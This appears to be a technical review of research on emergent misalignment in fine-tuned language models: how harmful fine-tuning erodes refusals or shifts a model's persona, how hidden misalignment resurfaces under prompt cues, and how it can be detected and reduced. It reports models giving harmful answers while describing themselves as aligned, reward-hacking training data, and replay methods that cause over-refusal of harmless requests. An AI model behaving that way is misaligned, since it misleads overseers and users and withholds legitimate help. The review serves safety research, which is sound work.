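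The common part can hide a fact without erasing it. Suppose the model gives Boston, the correct town for someone in A, a score of 5, every other town in A's half 3, and every town in B's half 2. If fine-tuning adds 4 to every town in B's half, those towns score 6 and the model names one of them. Boston still leads its own half, so the model is right again if the 4 points go away. A fact is lost only when the scores within its own half change so much that the right answer no longer leads there.

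The common part arises because sentences about different people share a template. In a simplified version of the model, the internal state h_a for an old fact moves at a rate of

dh_a/dt = −α · δ̄

where α measures how much the representations of different facts have in common and δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right side contains nothing about the particular old fact, so all the old facts move together. The shift later reverses because the network rescales each internal state to a fixed length, so a large common part leaves less room for the details that identify a fact. Once the model has learned those details for the new people, the shift gets in their way, and training undoes it.

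However, old knowledge doesn't always recover. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked facts it already knew. Its old knowledge recovered when the new facts were arbitrary ones about invented people, but not when they were about the makers of real products. The kind of product is a clue to its maker, so the common shift stays useful. Even then, most of the old facts were still in the model. Removing the largest single direction from each weight update restored them, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

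If refusals behave like these facts, harmless fine-tuning should hide them for as long as it continues. Ordinary helpful answers don't begin with a refusal, so a general shift towards complying would stay useful throughout the fine-tuning. That would fit Guo and colleagues' finding that a signal for compliance outweighs a surviving signal for refusal. But this is an analogy, because Palit and colleagues studied only facts, in one pretrained model.

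### How quickly a misaligned model recovers

Emergent misalignment can disappear quickly too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each on secure code, its misalignment score was 0.1%. Using correct health advice instead brought the score down to 0.5% in the same number of steps. On a wider set of tests, all the misaligned behaviours became less common, but some had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps.

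It seems unlikely that so few examples, especially ones about health, could rebuild a character that training had erased. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so some of the coding habit seems to have survived after the malicious behaviour had almost gone. This partly answers the objection raised on LessWrong to Tennant and colleagues' realignment experiment, that a second round of training may simply make the model forget the first.

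Misalignment can also remain hidden after further training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained the insecure-code GPT-4o on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. After 10,000, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code training data, the rate was 0.41%, ten times the rate without that instruction. Training on Alpaca instead gave consistent results. The rate is low, but the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction, so the second training had not fully erased the effect of the first.

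A similar cue exposed misalignment in a model that had seemed free of it. Betley and colleagues trained a control model on data in which users ask for insecure code for a class, and it showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data but framed the questions as material for a class, and 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers under the same framing. In GPT-4o the effect was slight (0.3%). A behaviour that seems never to have been learned may therefore appear only with the right prompt, which weakens the earlier evidence that an innocent reason for the code prevents broad misalignment.

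Models also seem to regain alignment more easily than they lose it. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misaligned models that learned from their original, well-behaved versions returned to about the same level of alignment as those versions. When well-behaved models learned from misaligned ones in the same ways, they became only partly misaligned. The suggested reason is the extensive safety training the models received at the start. If that is right, some of the effect of that training lasted through the misalignment.

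Some recoveries are slow or incomplete. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) examines models that attackers had deliberately made unsafe, and finds that the success of repair depends on the model and on the methods used to corrupt and repair it. Most repair methods did little for a Gemma 2 model, and some attempted repairs made a model less safe.

Counting examples can also make recovery look faster than it is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. The abstract states that rapid realignment largely disappears once the lengths match, but the results mainly show that the team could then misalign the realigned model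 again. Either way, the number of tokens is a better measure of the amount of retraining than the number of examples.

### Self-description recovers before behaviour

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) asked whether a model's description of itself changes along with its behaviour. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 samples of insecure code, then on the same number of correct answers or samples of secure code. Because the second dataset was as large as the first, the experiment doesn't test how quickly a model recovers.

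At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers were, whether the models preferred good or bad conduct in hypothetical choices, and whether the models described themselves as harmful, evil or dishonest. The table gives averages over the three model sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is worse.

| Training and measure | After misalignment | After realignment |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, harmful answers | 0.71 | 0.43 |
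| Trivia, stated intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Trivia, self-description | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code, harmful answers | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code, stated intentions | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Code, self-description | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The average for harmful answers had been 0.07 before any fine-tuning. In the trivia models, stated intentions and self-description recovered much more than the answers did. The full-sized GPT-4.1 nearly recovered on all three, but the smaller models kept giving harmful answers while describing themselves as mostly harmless.

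If one character governed everything a model said and did, its answers should have improved together with its self-description. Realignment may have restored the character but not all the refusals that the wrong answers had disrupted, since many of the test prompts were designed to provoke abuse or harmful advice. The model would then show both a trait shift and forgetting. But the scoring may explain part of the gap, because the team kept only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt, which makes occasional lapses look typical.

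### Hidden behaviour or a changed character

If a few examples restore the old behaviour, and a model that never had it would need many more, then training had not erased it. But a reversible change of character would also be expected to allow fast recovery. Under the persona selection model, harmful training only makes the careful Assistant less probable, and good answers make it more probable again. Training on ten refusals would therefore restore refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat whether the obedient-agent training had blocked access to it or given the model an obedient character. The common shift reported by Palit and colleagues doesn't distinguish between these explanations either, because a change of character could also move the model's internal states in a common direction.

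What might separate them is which data bring about the recovery. A blocked behaviour should return once training stops pushing towards whatever blocked it, even if the new data carry no moral content. A changed character should need evidence of a better one. An experiment could start from a single misaligned model and retrain one copy on trait-relevant data and another on neutral data. Whether an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is trait-relevant could depend on the quantity

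log P(y | x, careful) − log P(y | x, malicious)

with both probabilities taken from the original model, instructed to play each part. Answers with a value near zero are neutral, because either character could have written them, and answers with a large positive value are evidence of a careful one. The trait-relevant answers should come from a different field from the harmful training, so that they don't simply correct the original lesson. Both datasets should have the same number of examples and tokens and move the model about equally far.

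| What happened to the old behaviour | Retraining on trait-relevant data | Retraining on neutral data |
|---|---|---|
| Training erased it | Slow recovery, at about the pace of a model that never had it | No recovery |
| It is still there, but blocked | Quick recovery | Often quick recovery too |
| The model's character changed | Quick recovery | Little recovery |

The experiment with real products suggests that neutral data can fail to unblock a behaviour, so the result in the last column needs a check. Researchers could apply the same two datasets to a second model that lost its refusals through harmless fine-tuning. If neutral data restored that model but not the malicious one, that would be good evidence for a change of character. They should also test the recovered models with prompts that resemble the harmful training data, in case the misalignment is still there.

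Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, comes closest to this design. He continued training models already misaligned by bad medical advice, using either corrected medical answers or ordinary chat, with the same number of examples, steps and answer tokens. The corrections left the misalignment rate 12.5 percentage points lower than the chat did (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 19.2, from three pairs of runs). Correct answers worked about equally well whether they addressed the questions used in the bad advice or other medical questions, so the models weren't just replacing particular answers.

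The content of the new data therefore affects recovery, as we would expect if fine-tuning had changed the model's character. But the corrections also directly reversed the medical lesson, and the friendly, helpful answers in the ordinary chat were mild evidence of a good character. Epifano also cites Tagade and colleagues (2026), who reversed emergent misalignment both with correct advice and with questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found that the reversal came with restored ability. Exam questions provide little evidence about character, so that result is easier to explain if the old behaviour was still there but blocked.

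## Whether a shared internal representation carries the change

A misaligned model's answers may not show whether training has damaged its old behaviour or changed its character, so researchers also examine what fine-tuning does inside the model. If harmful datasets change the Assistant's character, bad medical advice and insecure code should both strengthen the same internal representation. If they instead cause forgetting, the only shared change we have reason to expect is damage to whatever supported the old behaviour.

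### How OpenAI found a "toxic persona"

The activations at one layer are a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number on the list rarely means anything to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few more meaningful parts. In the notation of *BLOCK-EM* (2026), an encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list of strengths z₁ to z_m, most of them zero, and a decoder uses these to approximate the original activations:

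h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something that recurs in text, such as sarcasm. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, as they do the trait for a persona vector, so they find out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They then used it to compare the post-trained GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on wrong advice or insecure code:

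1. They averaged each feature's strength over 44 test prompts and ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had increased them.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of 1,000 high-ranking features, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token.
3. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent, and checked that subtracting these features made the fine-tuned models behave better.

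The most powerful of the ten was the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats, to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without scruples. It is stronger on such a jailbreak than on an ordinary prompt 96% of the time.

When the researchers added the feature, the original GPT-4o answered like a cartoon villain. For example, when offered a wish, it asked for control over everyone's life. Subtracting the feature suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In the main experiments, the increase in this feature alone also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones.

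Another test suggests why training strengthens the feature. Adding it to the original model, without fine-tuning, lowered the training loss on every dataset of wrong advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. The model therefore predicts bad advice better when the feature is active, so gradient descent can reduce the loss by strengthening it. This is some of the most direct evidence for the trait-shift explanation, because it links the training data to a representation that existed before fine-tuning.

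The feature can also change without an apparent change in behaviour. It rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. After the researchers realigned the insecure-code model with correct health advice, the feature fell but did not return to its original level. That agrees with Dubiński and colleagues' finding that a realigned model can still misbehave when a prompt resembles its harmful training data.

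But the results fit several related bad personas better than a single toxic one. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while steering it towards a feature for satire did increase errors. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. Training on obviously wrong advice strengthened a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and training on subtly wrong advice strengthened one for understatement. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour.

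### A direction that several models share

Soligo and colleagues used a simpler method in 2025, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They computed a direction v in the same way as a persona vector, but from a fine-tuned model's own misaligned and aligned answers:

v = h̄_misaligned − h̄_aligned

As OpenAI's researchers summarise the results, adding v to an aligned model made it misaligned. Ablating v, which means removing the part of the activations that lies along it, made many different misaligned models more aligned. With v̂ for v scaled to length 1, ablation replaces h with

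h − (h · v̂) v̂

Models trained on different datasets also gave similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (identical directions would score 1, and unrelated ones about 0). Soligo and colleagues therefore called the direction convergent. They also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment, so the general direction was not the only one that mattered.

In August 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* challenged the claim of convergence. Its researchers suspected that the directions agreed because the datasets had a similar format, in which a user asks for advice and the assistant gives it. They also extracted directions from models trained on other formats, including advice rewritten as code. In the table, "aesthetic" refers to harmless answers that express unpopular tastes. Training on these answers can also produce emergent misalignment.

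| Original model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic answers | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic answers as code | −0.12 |

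In Olmo, the directions for medical advice and insecure code have essentially nothing in common. One possible reason, suggested by the similarity of 0.46 between the two versions of the medical advice, is that a difference between averages picks up anything that distinguishes the two groups of answers, including their style. Part of what looks like a direction for misalignment may therefore be a direction for format. That weakens the claim of convergence, but it also means that a low similarity doesn't prove the models are misaligned in different ways.

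The team then ran ablations on the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The increase is surprising because the two directions overlap so little (at most 0.10 at any layer) that removing one takes away no more than 1% of the other's squared length. The insecure-code direction may contain something that had been suppressing misaligned answers in the medical model, or perhaps removing it just disturbed the model. Ablating a few random directions would help distinguish between these explanations.

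### Distance from the training data

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* used 822 real user prompts that leave room for an evil answer. For each prompt, it measured how far the original model's activations lay from the average for the training prompts, as 1 minus the cosine similarity, and scored the fine-tuned model's answers. The average correlation between distance from the training data and evil answers was −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the same models showed almost no correlation (−0.07).

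The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the score of a single answer. The team sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores over groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise, and chose the layer with the best correlation for each model. For the three advice datasets, nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, so the correlation may just reflect the greater freedom that open questions give a misaligned model. This explanation doesn't apply to insecure code, where the team found no strong relation between distance and open-endedness.

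Format also affected behaviour. Rewriting datasets in another format while keeping their content lowered misalignment rates by 52.5% on average. In one example, a false statement about who may donate blood became a function that returned the same false answer. The team attributes the drop to advice resembling the test questions more closely than code does. But they report drops from converting code to advice as well as advice to code, and closer resemblance should have increased misalignment in the first case. Rewriting may therefore also have weakened the examples in some other way.

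Finally, the team compared fine-tuning on insecure code with two ways of prompting the original models to be evil. The table shows the correlation between a prompt's distance from the insecure-code data and evil answers. A strongly negative number means the model gave more evil answers to prompts close to that data.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
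|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

Telling the models to be evil produced almost no correlation on average (−0.08), and the team concludes that emergent misalignment differs from a general change of persona. But this average combines opposite results, since the instruction produced the same pattern as fine-tuning in Olmo and the reverse in Gemma. The prompted models were also more evil overall, averaging 50 out of 100 compared with 28 for the fine-tuned ones. An explicit instruction specifies the character more clearly, so some of the difference may be a matter of strength.

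These results are good evidence against a single global switch. If fine-tuning had flipped one, the model should behave badly wherever it has the chance, and the direction that controls its malice shouldn't depend on whether it was trained on advice or code. Adding a few meaningless tokens to a question should also have little effect, but it changed how evil the answers were by 50 points or more in the four fine-tuned models the team tested. Distance did not predict these changes, but a direction the team fitted to the fine-tuned model's own scores predicted them moderately well.

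None of this makes forgetting a more likely explanation. Distance may predict where a change will appear, but the training answers determine what the change is. The measure of distance depends only on the prompts, and OpenAI's researchers wrote correct and incorrect answers to the same questions. The two versions of each dataset are therefore equally far from any test prompt, but only training on the incorrect answers made GPT-4o malicious.

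Forgetting could also be strongest on prompts that resemble the training data, since these probably depend on more of the same weights. One could test this by fine-tuning a model on correct answers and checking whether it loses more refusals on prompts similar to the training data than on dissimilar ones.

The persona selection model is also consistent with the distance results. Under this model, fine-tuning leaves a range of possible characters, so a prompt that resembles the harmful examples could bring out a bad one more often. But the more the character depends on the prompt, the less this explanation differs from saying that bad behaviour spreads to similar questions.

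### Shared attention heads

Two models could have similar internal directions and still produce misaligned answers by different means. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components among the attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another.

Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice and extracted a misalignment direction from each model. Then they copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards the misalignment direction. Of 368 heads, the same three were among the five with the largest effect in all three models. Heads chosen at random would almost never overlap this much. But some agreement was to be expected,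 because the models share a starting point and all three directions were computed from the same 50 pairs of answers.

They next reversed the procedure. As each fine-tuned model wrote its answers, they replaced the output of its top five heads with that of the original model's heads. For comparison, they did the same with random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
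|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Coherence did not fall, and the number of correct answers to 30 mathematics questions changed by at most one. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Moving their outputs from one fine-tuned model to another recovered between 59% and 119% of their original effect on the probability the model assigned to prewritten misaligned answers.

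These heads clearly help produce the behaviour, at least in this small model and on the nine prompts tested. But the result is less useful for choosing between the two explanations, because restoring a head's original output undoes whatever fine-tuning did to it. Restoring the outputs would reduce the behaviour just as much whether the heads had stopped carrying a signal that restrained the model or started carrying a malicious one. All three datasets also consist of advice, the format in which the directions already agreed. Repeating the test with insecure code would show whether the same heads are still involved when the format changes.

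### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

Another way to test for a single persona is to ask a model about itself. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (April 2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six harmful datasets, then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

The models trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96 to 100% of trials, while those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each question, these last three models gave harmful answers to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions respectively. The paper calls these three "inverted-persona" models. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same division, though less sharply.

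The models also had to pick which of two answers they would be more likely to give. One was their own, and the other was a substitute that was harmful if theirs was harmless, and vice versa. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but 14% when it was harmful. The financial model picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time.

The model fine-tuned on insecure code describes itself as good, which is awkward for the persona account because insecure code is the standard example of emergent misalignment. The account would need an independent measurement to show that the model's new character is a liar, or is careless and thinks well of itself. Without one, a character that can be openly malicious in one answer and sincerely or deceptively virtuous in the next explains very little. The models' self-ratings did move somewhat towards misalignment,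 from 0.04 to between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The activations suggest that harmful behaviour and self-description can change separately. In every model, the direction that distinguished harmful from harmless answers was nearly at right angles to the one that distinguished bad from good self-ratings. This evidence is weaker than it seems because choosing a label or a number is a different task from writing advice, which alone might explain the difference.

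The directions for harmful answers were more alike across models, with similarities of 0.65 to 0.81 among the three models that described themselves as misaligned. But the medical model's direction was also similar (0.70 to 0.72) to those of the legal and security models, which described themselves as aligned. Models can therefore share much of the internal representation that accompanies harmful answers and still describe themselves differently.

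### What steering proves

Steering shows that a direction can control a behaviour, but not that fine-tuning changed the behaviour through that direction, let alone that fine-tuning changed nothing else.

Trait shift and forgetting can produce the same misbehavior. Suppose a model gives harmful answers whenever p − r is above zero, where p is the strength of a malicious persona and r is the strength of whatever restrains it. The original model has p = 1 and r = 3, so p − r is −2 and it behaves well. One fine-tune raises p to 4, which is a trait shift. Another lowers r to 0, which is forgetting. In both cases p − r becomes 1 and the model misbehaves.

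Subtracting 2 from p makes either fine-tuned model behave well again, and adding 3 to p makes the original model misbehave. Steering along p therefore gives the same results for both fine-tunes, so telling them apart requires measuring p and r before and after fine-tuning.

OpenAI's researchers found that the toxic persona feature rose in the misaligned models, which makes their case much stronger than steering alone would. But their ranking counts only increases, so a feature that supported restraint and then faded could not appear near the top. The toxic persona feature ranked tenth. None of the nine features that rose more on average was among the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, so fine-tuning clearly changed other things too.

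### What forgetting would look like inside a model

In a contrasting case, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written answers and code, some flawed and some sound. Within five to ten steps, some of the resulting models became partly incoherent and gave answers that the grader counted as misaligned. One model, asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, ended its advice by suggesting urinating on the lawn every morning.

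Flawed data caused only slightly more misalignment than sound data, and not consistently. Misalignment rose together with incoherence, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. When GPT-4o made small, often almost imperceptible edits to the human answers, training on the edited versions produced less misalignment and less incoherence. This suggests the problems came from training on text unlike the model's own, as the work on on-policy data would predict. The researchers don't call this forgetting, but it is what one would expect if training had disturbed the model without giving it a new character.

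Direct evidence for forgetting would be a weakening of whatever supported the lost behaviour inside the model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which also uses sparse autoencoders, reports such weakening. After harmful fine-tuning, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay grew stronger in every model tested, while features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and assistant identity grew weaker. Both explanations fit this result. Training may have damaged the weaker features, or it may have shifted the model towards a manipulative character that uses them less. If the same features weakened as much after training on harmless answers to the same questions, damage would be more likely.

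Researchers could also run the same prompts through the base model, the post-trained model and the fine-tuned model and compare the activations. If forgetting is the cause, fine-tuning should move the activations back towards those of the base model. Zhang and colleagues found that the activations for a test prompt before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards, whether they came from the pretrained model or the post-trained one. Earlier representations therefore influence which prompts get misaligned responses, but this doesn't show that the model has moved back towards those representations.

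The most informative experiment would change the two sets of features separately. Researchers could take a misaligned model and restore its refusal features to their original strength while leaving its persona features raised. In a second copy, they could return the persona features to their original strength and leave the refusal features weakened. If the first copy refused harmful requests again but still gave malicious advice, and the second stopped giving malicious advice but still complied with harmful requests, the model would have undergone both forgetting and a trait shift. The insecure-code version of GPT-4o would be a good control because it kept most of its refusals, so restoring its refusal features should have little effect.

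## Which remedies each explanation supports

Remedies for forgetting keep a model close to its old behaviour while it learns something new. Remedies for a correlated trait shift let the model learn from the new examples without taking on the character traits they suggest. Most of these remedies work in at least some experiments. The most informative experiments test a remedy for one cause on a side effect that people usually attribute to the other, and it often works there too.

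### Replaying safety examples

Replay mixes examples from earlier training into the new training data. Alssum and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples and then trained it on 5,000 mathematics problems. The methods that use stored safety examples had access to 250.

| Method | Unsafe answers (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 | 22.0 |
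| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 23.8 |

A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) stores safety examples but doesn't train on them directly. At each step, it computes one gradient for the new data, g, and another for the stored examples, g_safe. If the inner product of the two is negative, the update would make the model less safe, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

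g ← g − (g · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) · g_safe

What remains is at right angles to g_safe, so a small step along it leaves the safety loss unchanged to a first approximation.

Elastic weight consolidation did worst here, although it comes most directly from the theory of forgetting. When the new task was programming, the method limited unsafe answers to 8.7%, but the model solved only 8.5% of the test problems, compared with 20.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that changes in a model's outputs predict forgetting better than changes in its weights do.

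Replay can also make a model refuse too much. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, the model trained with Dark Experience Replay refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. With Learning without Forgetting, which stores no refusals, the rate was only 3.0%.

### Whether replay preserves refusals or teaches them

Replay could preserve a model's old refusals or teach it new ones. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* separates these possibilities by using the same 500 stored examples in three ways. In 350 of the examples, a harmful request is paired with a refusal, and in the other 150, a harmless but suspicious-looking request is paired with a helpful answer. One version of the training taught the model these written answers, another only penalised departures from the original model's output scores on the same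 examples, and a third did both.

The table shows results after training on three tasks in turn, averaged over three task orders. "Wrongly refused" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: wrongly refused | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
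| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Tasks and written answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Tasks and old output scores | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Tasks and both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

The original Mistral model complied with more than half of the harmful requests. Replay with written answers therefore taught it to refuse requests it had never refused, rather than preserving its existing safety. Matching the old output scores kept both models close to their original behavior, whether safe or unsafe, as a remedy for forgetting should.

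The refusals may also have worked differently inside the model. The experimenters computed a refusal direction for each trained model by comparing its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then removed that direction. In Llama, this eliminated 71% of refusals in the model trained on old output scores, but only 6% in the one trained on written answers. The second model may refuse through a different mechanism from the original's, although its refusals could instead depend on a direction at a different layer. A low rate of harmful answers after replay therefore doesn't show that the old safeguard survived, or that the model had one before.

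Balancing the stored examples equally between refusals and helpful answers lowered Mistral's rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests by 11 to 15 points in the two task orders tested, but raised its rate of harmful answers by 1 to 6 points.

### Penalties and smaller steps

A developer without any safety examples can still penalise movement away from the starting model. The usual penalty is the KL divergence between the outputs of the model in training, π, and those of the original, π₀. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, made its strength depend on the data:

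L = (1 − β) · L_new + β · KL(π ‖ π₀), with β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s

L_new is the ordinary training loss, and s is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how risky the current examples are. The estimate comes from either a judge model or a simple classifier applied to the original model's activations before that model answers. The penalty is strong for risky examples and weaker for ordinary ones, so the model can learn more freely from the ordinary ones.

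Goel and colleagues trained five models on 300 harmful requests with harmful answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised attack success rates to about 97%. The rates ended between 4% and 14% with fixed-strength regularisation, and between 2% and 9% with the adaptive penalty.

Training on harmful answers directly taught the models to comply with harmful requests, so attack success could rise without any forgetting. The penalty kept the models safe by preventing them from learning this compliance. Since the penalty can work even when forgetting isn't the cause, its success after training on harmless data is weak evidence that forgetting was the problem there.

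The same methods were less reliable when Goel and colleagues trained the models to be the "Absolutely Obedient Agent", this time with 100 examples. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the adaptive penalty cut the attack success rate from 19.7% to 0.8% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 22.8% to 16.0% in Qwen2.5-7B. If the training requests were harmless, as in the original obedient-agent experiment, that might explain the weaker result. The penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, so it doesn't directly restrain answers to harmful requests outside the training data.

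A lower learning rate is the simplest way to reduce forgetting. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it can substantially reduce the decline in general ability, with comparable performance on the target task. It didn't always eliminate the decline, and neither did the other methods they tried, including LoRA, averaging the weights of models, and their own method of reweighting the training loss token by token. They studied general abilities rather than refusals, but Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates generally damaged safety more.

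A smaller step limits every kind of change, so it should help against a trait shift too. Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code results suggest that stopping early works similarly. Neither method guarantees safety, since under Awasthi and colleagues' theorem even a small movement of the weights can cause spillover.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted trait in the training prompts, then omits that instruction when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested this on harmless traits by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals.

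The persona selection model suggests why this might work. In the earlier invented example of Bayes' rule, a malicious assistant was ten times as likely as a careful one to write insecure code, so two examples made malice as likely as not. Suppose the system prompt now includes an instruction to act maliciously, and a careful assistant following it writes insecure code 45% of the time, against 50% for a malicious one. Each example then multiplies the odds of malice by only about 1.1, so it takes 44 examples to make malice as likely as not.

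That is still far fewer than the 6,000 examples in the insecure-code dataset. If inoculation works on a dataset that large, either the prompt makes the two kinds of assistant almost equally likely to give the trained answers, or the model doesn't update strictly by Bayes' rule.

Tan and colleagues offer a less literal version of this account. When a prompt already brings out the trait, the model is more likely to produce the training answers, so there is less pressure to change its behaviour in general. Telling GPT-4.1 during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and from examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), while the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

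The same prompt helped when the training answers expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Those answers contain no malice, so a prompt about malice probably helped because the training had somehow pushed the model towards a malicious character.

Control prompts strengthen this argument. For insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors was effective, but a similarly worded prompt saying only that users often ask for code was not. If inoculation merely gave the model an unusual prompt to attach its new behaviour to, the second prompt should have worked too.

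Some of the unwanted behaviour still becomes tied to the context, though. Tan and colleagues found that the inoculated insecure-code models could still become misaligned when a system prompt told them that they write secure code. Small changes in wording also mattered. Prompts that mentioned malice removed almost all the misalignment, while prompts that mentioned only evil were somewhat less effective.

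### Rewriting the data

Developers can also rewrite the examples so that they no longer suggest a bad character. Betley and colleagues did this in their educational control by changing the requests so that users asked for the insecure code. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on this data behaved much like inoculated ones, which suggests that the educational context is a kind of inoculation.

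This remedy has a similar weakness, since Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers by presenting the test questions as material for a class. Rewriting the answers avoids this problem if the flaw isn't part of the intended task, as with Yan and colleagues' mathematics solutions without shortcuts. But someone who wants a model to produce insecure code, perhaps to test a security scanner, can't correct the answers without losing the skill.

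### Steering towards the trait during training

Preventative steering adds a persona vector v to the model's activations during training:

h̃ = h + ε · v

Here h is the activation at one layer, and ε sets the strength. After training, the developer removes the vector. If the vector already makes the model's answers more evil, the weights don't need to change as much in that direction to fit evil examples. If it makes them too evil, training pushes the weights the other way.

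*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared steering during training with inoculation, using openly evil answers as the training data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with inoculation. To choose comparable strengths for the two methods, the team also trained the model on the same answers written entirely in capital letters. At the chosen strengths, the model wrote only about half its text in capitals, compared with nearly all of it after ordinary fine-tuning. Stronger settings blocked the evil trait almost completely, but they also blocked the capitals.

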